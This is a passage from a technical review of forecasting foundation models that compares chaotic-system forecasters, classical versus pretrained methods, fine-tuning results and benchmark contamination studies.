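where d is the dimension of the set of states to which the system keeps returning. If d is 2, halving the error takes four times as much history, but if d is 6, it takes 64 times as much. The method also assumes that the system's behaviour doesn't change over time. Zhang and Gilpin recommend it as a baseline for testing forecasters, not as a replacement for them.

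### Why short-term accuracy and long-run behaviour come apart

Suppose a chaotic series has mean 0 and variance 1, and the forecast reaches so far ahead that the history gives no information about the value y at that time. Any forecast ŷ with the right mean is then independent of y, and its expected squared error is

$$\mathbb E\big[(y-\hat y)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(y)+\mathrm{Var}(\hat y).$$

A flat line at 0 has a squared error of 1, while a realistic forecast that keeps fluctuating like the true series has an error of 2. Training a network to minimise squared error therefore rewards the flat line, even though the real system never behaves that way. Zhang and Gilpin saw forecasts from TimesFM and Time-MoE move towards the mean for this reason. The first Chronos model was instead trained to predict probabilities for discrete values, which encourages it to keep producing varied patterns.

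Conversely, replaying a random stretch of a long history gives roughly the right distribution of values but is useless for predicting the next step. Researchers therefore measure long-run behaviour separately by comparing how often the real and predicted series visit each region and which frequencies they contain.

Good scores on both kinds of measure don't show that a model has inferred the rule, since parroting can achieve them by copying. Zhang and Gilpin suggest testing models on tasks that copying can't solve, such as inferring a hidden parameter or predicting a kind of behaviour absent from the history.

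### Panda and DynaMix

Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained Panda, a transformer with 21 million parameters, on about 20,000 simulated chaotic systems. They generated these from 129 known systems by randomly changing the systems' parameters, letting one system drive another, and discarding combinations that weren't chaotic. Like Chronos-2, Panda divides series into patches and alternates attention over time with attention across variables.

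The researchers held out 20 of the original systems and tested Panda on about 9,300 systems derived from them. Panda forecast these systems more accurately than TimesFM, Time-MoE, DynaMix and a version of Chronos trained further on Panda's data. It also beat that version of Chronos on recordings of a double pendulum, crawling worms and electronic circuits. The test systems were generated in the same way as the training systems, so the recordings are the harder test of transfer.

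The variety of training systems mattered more than the number of examples from each. When Lai and colleagues increased the number of systems from about 156 to 20,000 while keeping the total amount of data constant, the error on new systems fell steadily. Panda trained only on systems with three variables, but it also beat the other methods on simulated flame fronts and turbulent flow, which vary across space as well as time.

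Panda's long-run behaviour is weaker. Over 512 steps, the distribution of its forecasts was closer to the truth than that of the further-trained Chronos (KL divergence of 3.93 against 4.72), but over 3,072 steps Chronos was slightly closer (5.93 against 6.14). Lai and colleagues say that they designed Panda for short-term accuracy and that its forecasts eventually return to the mean.

DynaMix follows the opposite priority. Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025), in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, gave it only about 10,000 parameters and trained it on 34 systems. It contains several small recurrent networks, called experts, each of which proposes the next state. Another network compares the current state with the context and chooses the experts' weights w:

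$$z_{t+1}=\sum_j w_{j,t}\,z^{(j)}_{t+1}.$$

The training procedure let DynaMix run on its own outputs for a while before resetting its state to match the data. DynaMix therefore learned from the delayed effects of its errors, and the resets kept training stable. Ordinary training gave much worse results on new systems.

On 54 new systems, with contexts of 2,000 steps and forecasts of 10,000, DynaMix reproduced long-run behaviour better than Panda, Chronos-2 and the other pretrained forecasters. Its forecasts ten steps ahead were about as accurate as those of the best competitors. It also matched, and sometimes beat, models fitted to each system's context. Hemmer and Durstewitz point out that Panda's training data included variations of these test systems, which should have helped Panda.

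They also gave DynaMix starting points outside the region the context covered, much like asking for y at x = 20. In the examples they show, it still followed the system's true paths. This is better evidence that it inferred a rule than accuracy near the observed states. On everyday data, the results were mixed. DynaMix had about half the error of Chronos on brain scans but more than twice as much on road traffic.

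Hemmer and Durstewitz object that parroting produces a repeating cycle, whereas chaos never repeats. In the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, errors grow at a rate of 0.87. The rate was 0.96 in DynaMix's forecast but only 0.02 in Chronos's. Zhang and Gilpin accept that parroted forecasts are periodic, but reply that a long enough copied stretch contains the right irregular behaviour. In their tests, parroting did better than DynaMix even on long-run measures. However, they gave every model one variable at a time, so DynaMix could not use the interactions between variables that it was designed for.

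*Zero-Shot Long-Term Forecasting in Foundation Models for Non-Autonomous Dynamical Systems* (2026) tests an extension of DynaMix that takes external influences as covariates. In a forecast for an oscillator driven by an outside force, the covariates were removed for two periods. The model continued the usual kind of motion and matched the true path again once the covariates returned. When it forecast human movement without any future covariates, its predictions drifted from the actual path.

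### Predicting a collapse that never occurred in the data

A system can also change its behaviour when a parameter crosses a threshold. Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026), in *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, simulated a food chain in which the parameter K describes how much food the environment can support. When K is below about 0.99976, the populations fluctuate indefinitely, but above that value they fluctuate for a while and then the predators die out. The researchers trained transformers with K set to 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, gave them the value of K as an input, and tested them at 1.0.

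The transformers kept predicting fluctuations and never predicted a collapse in any trial, either in this system or in the three others tested. Reservoir computing, which trains only the output weights of a fixed random recurrent network, did predict the collapses, though not their exact timing. Zhai and colleagues trained each transformer on a single system, so the experiment doesn't directly test models like Panda, which learn from thousands of systems. But it does show that a model can forecast accurately at known parameter values without having learned how the system depends on the parameter.

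Hemmer and Durstewitz acknowledge that DynaMix also has trouble with such tipping points. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) trace the failures of earlier models trained on many systems to three mismatches between the models' structure and typical physical systems. They report that models changed to address these mismatches forecast accurately beyond tipping points without retraining on data from the new regime.

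## When fine-tuning or fitting still pays

As a dataset grows, a model fitted to it may catch up with a pretrained model that was more accurate at first. Fine-tuning is meant to combine what a model learned in pretraining with what it can learn from the new dataset, but in forecasting it has brought small average gains and often made forecasts of short series worse.

### The break-even point

The break-even point n* is the smallest number of training examples at which a model fitted to the dataset does at least as well as a pretrained model used as it is:

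$$n^*=\min\{n:\ \text{error}_{\text{fitted}}(n)\le\text{error}_{\text{pretrained}}\}.$$

The table shows three error curves based on invented numbers. The fitted model's error is 0.80 + 4/√n, where n is the number of examples. One pretrained model always receives the same input, so its error stays at 0.90. Another receives the n examples in its context and has an error of 0.85 + 1/√n.

| Training examples | Fitted model | Pretrained, same input throughout | Pretrained, reads the examples |
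|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.60 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1,600 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 3,600 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 6,400 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The fitted model needs 1,600 examples to match the pretrained model with constant input, and 3,600 to match the one that reads the examples. If the fitted model's error levelled off at 0.92 instead of 0.80, it would never match either.

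### Thirty forecasting datasets

Jerome and Simon (July 2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, measured this point on 30 datasets. They used the first 60% of each series for training and the last 20% for testing. They took the most recent 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the training part and fitted four classical methods to each (seasonal naive, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and XGBoost). At each size, they compared the best of these with the best of six pretrained forecasters (versions of Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama).

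All models could use the earlier history when forecasting, even if they had been trained on only 2% of it. The pretrained forecasters' error is therefore constant, as in the table's third column. The comparison is useful to a company that already has the history and wants to know how much training is worthwhile, but it doesn't show how well a pretrained forecaster would do with a short history.

| Result | Datasets | Break-even point |
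|---|---|---|
| Pretrained forecaster ahead at every training size | 16 | none |
| Classical method ahead with at most 5% of the training data | 6 | 21 to 6,324 values |
| Classical method ahead only with 20% or more | 8 | 24 to 22,177 values |

On two of the last eight datasets, the pretrained forecaster was ahead again when the classical methods had all the training data. This means zero-shot forecasts beat fully trained classical methods on 18 of the 30 datasets. Some margins were tiny, such as 0.4% on US births, but others were very large. The best pretrained forecaster won on pedestrian counts, with a MASE of 0.381 against 1.291 for the best classical method. ARIMA won on monthly data from the M3 competition, with 0.602 against 2.061 for the best pretrained forecaster.

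The classical methods needed less data than the percentages suggest. For seven of the eight datasets in the bottom row, the break-even point was between 24 and 197 values, because the series were short. On 10 of the 14 datasets with a break-even point, a classical method won at the smallest size on which it could run. On those 10, the measured curves never cross, so the true break-even point may be lower. The outcome therefore often depended more on whether the series suited a simple method than on how much data that method had.

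The figure of 18 could easily change with other models. Jerome and Simon did not tune the classical methods, and they fitted exponential smoothing and ARIMA to at most the latest 200 values. They also averaged each large collection of series into a single one, so no model could learn from thousands of shops at once. But they also left out stronger pretrained forecasters such as Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3.

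### Which series favour fitting

The six datasets with early break-even points were mostly smooth. Jerome and Simon measured this with the noise ratio, which is the standard deviation of the changes between neighbouring values divided by the standard deviation of the values. Its median was 0.05 for these six, 0.25 for the datasets where the pretrained forecasters always won, and 0.44 for the eight that broke even late. If a series changes little from one step to the next, a simple extrapolation is hard to beat. Jerome and Simon had expected noisy series to break even early, and they treat the opposite pattern as a hypothesis for further tests.

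They then trained a random forest to predict the type of result from a series' length, seasonality, noise ratio and autocorrelation, which measures how closely values resemble earlier ones. The random forest was right for 40.0% of the datasets, while always guessing the most common result would have been right for 53.3%.

Jerome and Simon recommend starting with a pretrained forecaster and skipping fine-tuning when a series has fewer than 700 training values and a seasonal strength of at least 0.05, meaning that seasonality accounts for at least roughly 5% of the variation around the trend. Ten datasets met both conditions. With less than 20% of the training data available, the pretrained forecasters beat classical methods on four of them, and no classical method had enough values to run on the other six. With all the training data, classical methods were ahead on four of the ten. The rule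 therefore adds little beyond the fact that fitting requires some data. For all other series, Jerome and Simon recommend a pilot test with classical methods trained on 5–10% of the data.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two small matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W:

$$h=Wx+BAx.$$

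If W is 768 by 768, it contains 589,824 numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 768 by 8 and A is 8 by 768, so training adjusts only 12,288 numbers, about 2% as many. B starts at zero, so training starts from the original model's predictions. After training, the software can add BA to W permanently, so predictions take no longer than before.

Jerome and Simon fine-tuned Chronos-Bolt and Moirai with LoRA. With all the training data, this reduced the error on 16 of the 30 datasets, but the median gain was only 0.6%. The error fell by more than 5% on 3 datasets and rose by more than 5% on 11. The largest increases were on short series, at 52% on weekly data from the M4 competition and 28% on quarterly M3 data. Full fine-tuning beat the unchanged forecasters on only 9 datasets. With very little training data, it sometimes failed completely. On hospital data, the largest Moirai model had a MASE of 20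 to 26, compared with 1.22 for the best forecaster without fine-tuning.

### How fine-tuning makes a model worse

The quarterly M3 series has only 26 training values, and each forecast covers 8 quarters. That leaves at most 18 different training windows, which overlap heavily. A network with millions of weights can easily learn chance patterns in those few years.

Fine-tuning can also overwrite what the network learned in pretraining, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *Advancing Semantic Caching for LLMs with Domain-Specific Embeddings and Synthetic Data* (2025), six rounds of training a text model on questions from the website Quora raised its precision by 22% on similar questions but lowered it by 8% on medical ones. Gentler training avoided the loss. Forgetting could matter even to a bakery that forecasts only its own sales, because those sales can change. After fine-tuning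 on two flat years, a forecaster might be slow to follow growth that the original model would have picked up.

Training can also be unstable. Jerome and Simon used one randomly chosen window per step, so each weight update depended on the peculiarities of that window. They used the same learning rate for every dataset and held out no validation data to decide when to stop.

In-context models carry a further risk because they may train on the same rows they later read as context. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* interprets fine-tuning as moving the model's prior towards the target population. In the earlier coin example, 7 heads in 10 tosses gave a prediction of 8/12 = 0.667 under a uniform prior. Suppose fine-tuning on those tosses has shifted the prior to Beta(8,4). Reading the same tosses as context then gives 15/22 = 0.682, the correct answer for 14 heads in 20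 tosses. The model is too confident because it has counted every toss twice. Real fine-tuning isn't an exact Bayesian update, but the example shows how it could make predicted probabilities worse even if accuracy doesn't fall.

### Studies with larger gains

Faw and colleagues lowered TimesFM's error by 7% by fine-tuning it. They trained for much longer than Jerome and Simon, who used at most 300 steps, and on whole collections of series rather than one averaged series.

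In *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026) tested a newer forecaster, Chronos-2, on the GIFT-Eval datasets. They trained for 4,000 steps with batches of 32 and used a LoRA learning rate one-fiftieth of Jerome and Simon's. The table shows the error of probabilistic forecasts relative to the seasonal naive forecast.

| Size of dataset | No fine-tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
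|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.423 | 0.477 | 0.577 |
| Medium | 0.364 | 0.357 | 0.387 |
| Large | 0.310 | 0.301 | 0.322 |

LoRA reduced the error by 2–3% on medium and large datasets and increased it by 13% on small ones. Full fine-tuning made Chronos-2 worse at every dataset size, though it slightly improved a much smaller forecaster, TTM, on large datasets. Laglil and colleagues did not tune the settings for each dataset, which may have contributed to the worse results.

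Fine-tuning Chronos-2 with LoRA on all the training data beat the unchanged model in 8 of 15 combinations of domain and forecast length and lost in 6. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that fine-tuning consistently improves accuracy. The paper also reports that the unchanged model was best in only 5 combinations, but that count compares it with the best of three fine-tuned versions, chosen after the test results were known.

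Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, found that even fine-tuned forecasting models did not consistently beat smaller models trained on all the data. They therefore removed the parts of the network that mattered least for the task and fine-tuned the rest. In tests with seven forecasting models and six benchmarks, this improved on ordinary fine-tuning and often beat strong specialised models.

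### Fine-tuning tabular models

*Exploring Fine-Tuning for Tabular Foundation Models* (Tanna, Seth and colleagues, January 2026) compared several strategies on six models. One was meta-learning, which repeatedly gives the model some labelled rows as context and trains it to predict the labels of other rows, so that training resembles later use. The table shows average results for four of the models on 155 datasets.

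| Model | Accuracy, unchanged | Meta-learning | Full fine-tuning | Calibration error, unchanged | Meta-learning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 85.1% | 85.2% | 84.6% | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| TabICL | 84.7% | 83.4% | 76.7% | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.077 |
| OrionMSP | 84.6% | 84.0% | 79.1% | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.047 |
| TabDPT | 84.1% | 82.6% | 82.0% | 0.031 | 0.056 | 0.055 |

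Only TabPFN tolerated fine-tuning well. Full fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 91.3% to 93.5% on tables with more than 100 columns and by 0.2 points on tables with 1,000 to 10,000 rows, but lowered it by 1.1 points on smaller tables and 2.1 points on larger ones. LoRA did not reliably prevent losses in accuracy. Tanna and colleagues recommend it for TabDPT, among other models, yet TabDPT's accuracy with LoRA fell to about 80% on the 155 datasets. The calibration figures for LoRA are probably a copying error, because they are identical to those for full fine-tuning even though the accuracies differ.

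The researchers also tested fairness on nine datasets with attributes such as sex or ethnicity. One measure was the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions. Full fine-tuning reduced TabICL's gap from 0.290 to 0.055, but its accuracy fell from 87% to 46%. A small gap alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that gives everyone the same prediction has no gap. Meta-learning gave a more useful result with OrionBiX, reducing the gap from 0.333 to 0.202 while accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. TabPFN's gap did not change.

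*On Finetuning Tabular Foundation Models* (Rubachev, Kotelnikov and colleagues, 2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion about fine-tuning with the second version of TabPFN. Full fine-tuning helped on almost all of the paper's standard datasets, which averaged about 15,000 rows. It raised TabPFN's average improvement over a tuned plain neural network from 1.2% to 3.2%, compared with 2.4% for tuned XGBoost. LoRA did about as well but took longer to train on all five datasets timed. The gains from fine-tuning grew with dataset size and were often statistically insignificant on small datasets.

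Training effort probably explains much of the disagreement. Rubachev and colleagues tried ten learning rates per dataset, checked validation error every ten steps and stopped when it no longer improved. They also predicted 1,024 rows per step. Fine-tuning this way reduced the error on Californian house prices from 0.398 to 0.382, but only to 0.396 with 2 rows per step. After successful fine-tuning, the model gave more attention to labelled rows whose outcomes resembled the query's. Results were less stable on datasets where the relation between inputs and outcomes changed over time, and fine-tuning often harmed predictions for one housing dataset.

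Amazon's Mitra-v2 uses fine-tuning by default, and *Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as statistically level with TabFM on TabArena. The released code, *mitra-finetune*, trains eight copies of the model for only 50 steps each at a low learning rate, checks each copy on different held-out rows and averages their predictions. New pretraining data also contributed to Mitra-v2's score, so the score doesn't measure the benefit of fine-tuning alone. For TabPFN, Prior Labs recommends fine-tuning only with at least 1,000 rows, and only after less demanding improvements have stopped helping.

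### Training, prediction and upkeep

Rubachev and colleagues found that fine-tuning TabPFN took 13 to 82 times as long as in-context prediction on the same dataset. Mitra-v2 takes an average of 18 minutes per TabArena classification dataset, and up to 84 minutes, on an H100 graphics processor. A fine-tuned in-context model still processes labelled rows when it predicts, so the user spends time on training without getting the fast predictions of a conventional model.

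Those fast predictions are a strong reason to fit a model. In *Beyond Foundation Models*, Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko (2026) used TabICLv2's data generator to find good settings for conventional models. They tried 4,000 settings on 4,000 generated datasets and kept 25 that worked well together, so a user has to fit only those 25. The table shows results on BeyondArena and the time to predict a single row.

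| Method | Elo | Time for one row |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, three sizes, with cache | 1,361–1,455 | 81–236 ms |
| LightGBM with added features and the 25 settings | 1,313 | 4.4 ms |
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 1,297 | 11 ms |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,279 | 243–3,308 ms |

TabPFN-3's times depend on whether the software caches the labelled rows and where it stores them. Six pretrained models, including TabPFN-3.5, ranked above LightGBM. But LightGBM led Kumo-Tabular on large datasets and on grouped and temporal splits, and it doesn't need a graphics processor.

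How often the data change matters as much as the number of predictions. The earlier break-even formula for computing time, F/(c − p), then counts the predictions between two changes. Once it includes the time C to prepare the in-context model's cache, the in-context model takes less time when that number is below

$$\frac{F-C}{c-p}.$$

Suppose fitting LightGBM takes ten minutes (F) and preparing TabPFN-3's cache takes ten seconds (C). Each prediction then takes 4.4 milliseconds with LightGBM (p) and 243 milliseconds with TabPFN-3 at its fastest (c). Fitting takes less total time above about 2,500 predictions. If a second on a graphics processor costs ten times as much as one on an ordinary processor, fitting is cheaper above only about 200 predictions.

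Computing may be a minor expense for small forecasting jobs. Jerome and Simon ran all their pretrained forecasts and fine-tuning in about four hours on one GPU, and the classical methods in about an hour on a CPU. Staff time and maintaining a GPU server could easily cost more.

When new data arrive, an in-context model needs a new cache and a conventional model needs refitting. With a fine-tuned model, the user can repeat the full training from the original weights, or continue from the latest version and risk more forgetting. *Evaluating Temporal Plasticity in Foundation Time Series Models for Incremental Fine-tuning* (2025) raises this problem for forecasters that keep receiving new data. The user also has to fine-tune again to benefit from a better release of the base model. With an in-context model, though, outdated rows can still affect predictions after new ones are added. If a new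 railway line changes house prices, the estate agent still has to decide which old sales to remove from the context, and needs recent sales to test that choice.

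## Whether the test datasets were really unseen

A forecaster's pretraining data may have included a public test dataset or something close to it. Very few commonly used datasets are certain to be new to every model. In the one case where researchers could check individual values, earlier exposure made little measurable difference. Pretrained forecasters also did well on most data recorded in 2026, but developers often use those kinds of data for pretraining.

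### Leakage and familiarity

Suppose a developer tests a forecaster on one bakery's sales for 2024. A good score could show skill at forecasting new series, but it could also come from one of these advantages:

- Direct leakage: the pretraining data included this bakery's 2024 sales.
- Indirect leakage: the pretraining data included closely related series from the same period, such as the 2024 sales of a café next door. If a street festival raised sales at both, the model may have learned when the jump came.
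- Domain familiarity: the pretraining data included thousands of other bakeries in earlier years, so the model has learned how bakery sales usually behave.

Leakage makes a score misleading, because next year's sales can't be in any model's training data. Familiarity with a kind of data is partly what pretraining is for, and it helps every user who has that kind of data. It becomes a problem when someone with another kind, such as hospital admissions, expects the same accuracy.

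### Datasets that no model has used

*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced the datasets used to train and test 22 published forecasters. Of the 401 datasets it found, only 6%, or about 24, had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. A dataset used to test one model has often been used to train another. For example, Australian electricity demand was in Lag-Llama's pretraining data but served as a zero-shot test for Chronos and TimesFM.

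Overlaps are hard to find because people rename, rescale and resample datasets. The same electricity records appear as "Electricity" in two collections and as "ECL" in a third. The Chronos pretraining data include solar power records for all US states at five-minute and hourly intervals, while GIFT-Eval uses the Alabama records at intervals from ten minutes to a week. Some developers treat the same records at different frequencies as separate data, but Meyer and colleagues count this as leakage because a model can learn the same trends and seasonal patterns from either version.

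### How much leakage can change a score

GIFT-Eval compared two versions of the forecaster Moirai, one of which had some of the test data in its pretraining. According to Meyer and colleagues, that version's mean percentage error was lower by 8 percentage points on short forecasts, 15 on medium ones and 29 on long ones. The advantage grew from 4 points for the smallest model to 34 for the largest. These averages are rough because the table behind them repeats twelve of one dataset's figures under another dataset. The two versions' pretraining data also differed in other ways, so leakage may not explain the whole difference.

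To measure indirect leakage, Meyer and colleagues trained two versions of a small transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indices such as Germany's DAX. The stock data ended in December 2019 for one version and continued through the market crash of 2020 for the other. Neither version was trained on the S&P 500, the American index that both then forecast for 2020.

Up to 1 May, the average error was 217 index points without the 2020 data and 190 with them. The mean improvement over ten training runs was about 12%, but individual runs ranged from 5% worse to 37% better. After 1 May, the two versions were equally accurate. The 2020 stock data helped even though the overlapping part was less than 1% of the training data.

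Some of the 12% may have another cause. Only the version with the 2020 data had trained on such a sharp crash, so it may have learned what crashes look like in general. The researchers also tuned its settings on data from the second half of 2020. The 12% doesn't apply directly to Chronos or TimesFM, because it comes from a small network trained for this experiment.

The effect can be larger when the series are more closely related. Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on passenger numbers for the Madrid metro. Extending the training data for buses, trains and roads into the test period cut the error by 43%, even though the model was not trained on any metro data.

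### Rain gauges inside and outside the training data

In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) measured the effect of direct leakage on Chronos, a released model. Its pretraining data include daily rainfall from one group of American weather stations, but not from other stations in the same national network. The researchers took about 300 stretches of data from each group, all from 2010 to 2014, each with 512 days of history and 64 days to forecast.

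They compared the first group with the released Chronos training files value by value. All but one of the 300 stretches matched exactly, and they dropped the exception. Half of the stations outside the training data were within 39 km of one inside it, so Chronos had been trained on much of the same weather from nearby stations. The comparison therefore measures how much training on a station's own record adds to the effects of this indirect leakage and of familiarity with similar data.

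The researchers used the loss that Chronos minimises in training, which is low when the model gives the observed values a high probability. MASE was useless here because about 73% of days were dry, so the median forecast was nearly always zero and models of very different sizes got almost identical scores.

If Chronos had memorised the rainfall, its loss should have been lower for stations in its training data. It was slightly higher for all four model sizes. Rainfall at those stations was harder to predict, but after an adjustment for this the loss was still about 2% higher, which could be chance. The data rule out a loss more than 5.2% lower for the training stations, at a one-sided confidence level of 97.5%. The limit rises to 5.7% if nearby stations, which record the same storms, count as one group. For the Chronos model with 46 million parameters, the limit was 4.8%. A reduction of that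 size would mean that the model gave the observed values about 10% more probability on average.

Five models from other families, whose listed training data don't include these stations, also did worse on the first group. This supports the explanation that rainfall in that group was harder to forecast. But the test would have reliably detected only a true gap of 11.5% or more, so it was not very sensitive. The limit is lower than that because the measured difference was in the opposite direction from the one leakage would cause.

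The check of training data covers only daily rainfall and one family of models. Yang and colleagues looked for other datasets but found none that had both values they could verify and a comparable group outside the training data.

### How often a model must see a series

Each rainfall record probably appeared too rarely in Chronos's training for the model to memorise it. Yang and colleagues estimate that each day appeared about 1.2 times in unmixed training examples, and that any exact 576-day stretch had about a 1 in 551 chance of appearing in training.

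To find out how many exposures memorisation takes, they continued training six models on rainfall data in which they had planted selected stretches. These were exact copies, near-duplicates with a correlation of 0.99 to the original, or blends of the original with another series. A planted stretch counted as detectable if the model improved clearly more on the original than on stretches it had never seen. The table gives the lowest number of exposures, up to 320, at which a stretch became detectable.

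| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 | never | never |
| Chronos, 709 million | 8 | never | never |
| TimesFM 1.0, 200 million | 9 | 16 | 20 |
| TimesFM 2.0, 500 million | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | never | 10, but not above |
| Moirai, small | never | never | never |

A single exposure left no detectable trace in the two models tested at that level, the larger Chronos and TimesFM 1.0. In ordinary pretraining, it may take even more exposures to leave a trace than the table suggests, because the planted copies made up 19% of the training data and no later training could overwrite them. Indirect leakage is a greater concern for TimesFM, which learned from near-duplicates and blends and probably went through its original training data several times.

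The result for Moirai is hard to reconcile with the GIFT-Eval comparison, in which leakage seemed to help it a lot. Perhaps the version with leakage had learned the general patterns of those datasets without memorising particular values. But the planted test covered only the smallest Moirai, which had also gained the least from leakage.

### Thirteen forecasters on data from 2026

Another way to exclude leakage is to test on events that happened after pretraining. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, September 2026) compared 13 methods on forecasts starting on 1 January 2026. Four methods were classical, three were machine-learning models trained on each dataset, and six were pretrained. The table shows the lowest mean MASE in each category.

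| Data | Series | Pretrained | Trained on the dataset | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia views, daily | 500 | 0.689 | 0.870 | 0.928 |
| Wikipedia views, weekly | 500 | 1.073 | 1.202 | 1.499 |
| Wikipedia views, monthly | 500 | 0.620 | 0.786 | 0.746 |
| Weather, hourly | 300 | 1.043 | 1.093 | 1.191 |
| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 0.895 | 0.903 | 1.024 |
| Electricity, hourly | 46 | 1.155 | 1.227 | 1.045 |
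| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 2.390 | 2.539 | 2.405 |

Moghadasi and Ghaderi count five wins for pretrained models. On electricity, Theta, a simple statistical method that combines a long-run trend with a smoothed recent level, did best, but its lead over the best pretrained models wasn't statistically significant. On exchange rates, all the methods did about equally well, even the seasonal naive forecast.

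The largest gain they report, 28% on weekly Wikipedia views, is over the best classical method. The gain over the best model trained on the dataset, a recurrent network, is 11%. On air quality, the gain is 13% over classical methods but only 1% over N-BEATS, another trained network, which is too small a difference to show that either is better. The advantage over every kind of fitted model was therefore large only on Wikipedia views.

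The pretrained models were also overconfident. On average, their 80% intervals contained 71% to 75% of the outcomes, while Theta's contained 89%. The two networks trained on each dataset were about as overconfident as the pretrained models, so pretraining may not be the cause.

### The release date of TimesFM-3

The test relies on the models being older than the data. Moghadasi and Ghaderi state that all six pretrained models came out before 1 January 2026, but this is wrong for TimesFM-3, which Jain and Sen announced on 31 August 2026. Its release date therefore doesn't rule out training on data from the test period.

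The developer's description of the training data gives better evidence. Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, the page that accompanies the model's weights, lists Wikipedia views up to November 2023, Google search trends up to the end of 2022, the pretraining collection published with GIFT-Eval, and synthetic data. Readers have to trust Google that this list is complete. If it is, TimesFM-3 had not seen the test data either.

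Leaving TimesFM-3 out hardly changes the results. The older TimesFM-2.5 had a MASE of 1.089 on weekly Wikipedia views, which is still 27% below the best classical method and 9% below the best trained network.

### Does familiarity explain the gains?

Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that pretrained models do best in domains covered by their pretraining data. The gains were largest on Wikipedia views, which made up most of the training data for TimesFM. Seasonal strength and spectral entropy, two measures of how regular a series is, did not explain the pattern.

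They then ranked the six pretrained models on each series. The TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better than the Chronos models on Wikipedia views, but only 0.09 places better elsewhere. The difference is statistically clear but small. For a random Wikipedia series and a random series from another domain, TimesFM's advantage over Chronos is larger on the Wikipedia series about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the domain made no difference.

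The datasets that Saha and Shmakov took from the original Chronos training data also include Wikipedia views, with 100,000 daily series, so the comparison is between more and less exposure. They include several electricity datasets and a very large weather collection as well. Yet pretrained models were not the best on electricity, and their lead on weather was modest, so exposure alone doesn't predict where they do well.

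The difference between the two families is also too small to account for the gains. On weekly views, Chronos-2's error was 26% below that of the best classical method, and TimesFM-3's was 28% below. Comparing models on the same series controls for how difficult the series are overall, but TimesFM's design may suit series with sudden bursts. Monthly views were also in TimesFM's training data, but Moirai-2 had the best average rank on them and Chronos-2 had the lowest mean error.

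Details of the test may explain other parts of the pattern. The hourly forecasts covered only 1 and 2 January. The electricity data came from Denmark, where New Year's Day is a public holiday, so a model that expected an ordinary Thursday would have been wrong. For the weekly data, the researchers set the season length to one week, so the classical methods could not use a yearly pattern. The exchange rates were all against the euro and tend to move together, so the 29 series provide less evidence than 29 independent series would.

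Moghadasi and Ghaderi call familiarity a hypothesis. A more direct test would be to pretrain the same network with and without Wikipedia views and compare the two versions on views from 2026.

### What a better test would hold out

Meyer and colleagues propose using only test data that is later than the latest pretraining data of any model in the comparison. This prevents both direct leakage and indirect leakage through other data from the same period. It also leaves developers free to train on whatever they like, which matters because nobody can reliably check what large training collections contain.

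Comparing a model's scores on older and later data can't show how much leakage inflated the older score, because the data may also have changed. When Yang and colleagues tested Chronos on rainfall from 2024 onwards, its loss was lower than on 2010–2014 data from the same group of stations, even though neither set was in its training data. This difference was about twice the gap in loss between stations inside and outside the training data. Comparing pretrained and fitted models on the same new data is therefore safer than comparing a model's new score with its old one.

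To separate familiarity from more general skill, a test also has to include domains that were absent from the pretraining data. For example, a forecaster pretrained on retail and electricity data up to 2025 could be tested on 2026 data from new shops and from hospital admissions. If its lead over fitted models shrinks from the shops to the hospitals, while the lead of a model pretrained on hospital data grows, familiarity is the likely reason. Such a test requires developers to disclose their training data, and it should use many starting dates so that one public holiday can't skew the result.

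Researchers who test on past data could still be influenced by outcomes they already know. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) therefore distinguishes a test on data recorded after a model's release from a live test, in which the model forecasts an outcome before it occurs. *Impermanent* (2026) introduced a live benchmark that uses activity on the software platform GitHub.

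*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader live test in June 2026, with eight pretrained and four classical forecasters on ten datasets. By squared error, TimesFM-2.5 had an average rank of 3.3, compared with 7.5 for ARIMA, the best classical method. For probabilistic forecasts, TimesFM-2.5's average rank was 9.2, behind ARIMA. Chronos-2 also did badly on these forecasts, although both pretrained models do well on older benchmarks.

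Wen and colleagues attribute this reversal to changes in the data over time. But over the next four weeks, the two models took turns at the top of the same probabilistic ranking. Changes that fast could also come from a scoring problem or the small amount of data. The Wikipedia dataset, for example, consists of the daily views of a single article.

### Fifty new datasets in TIME

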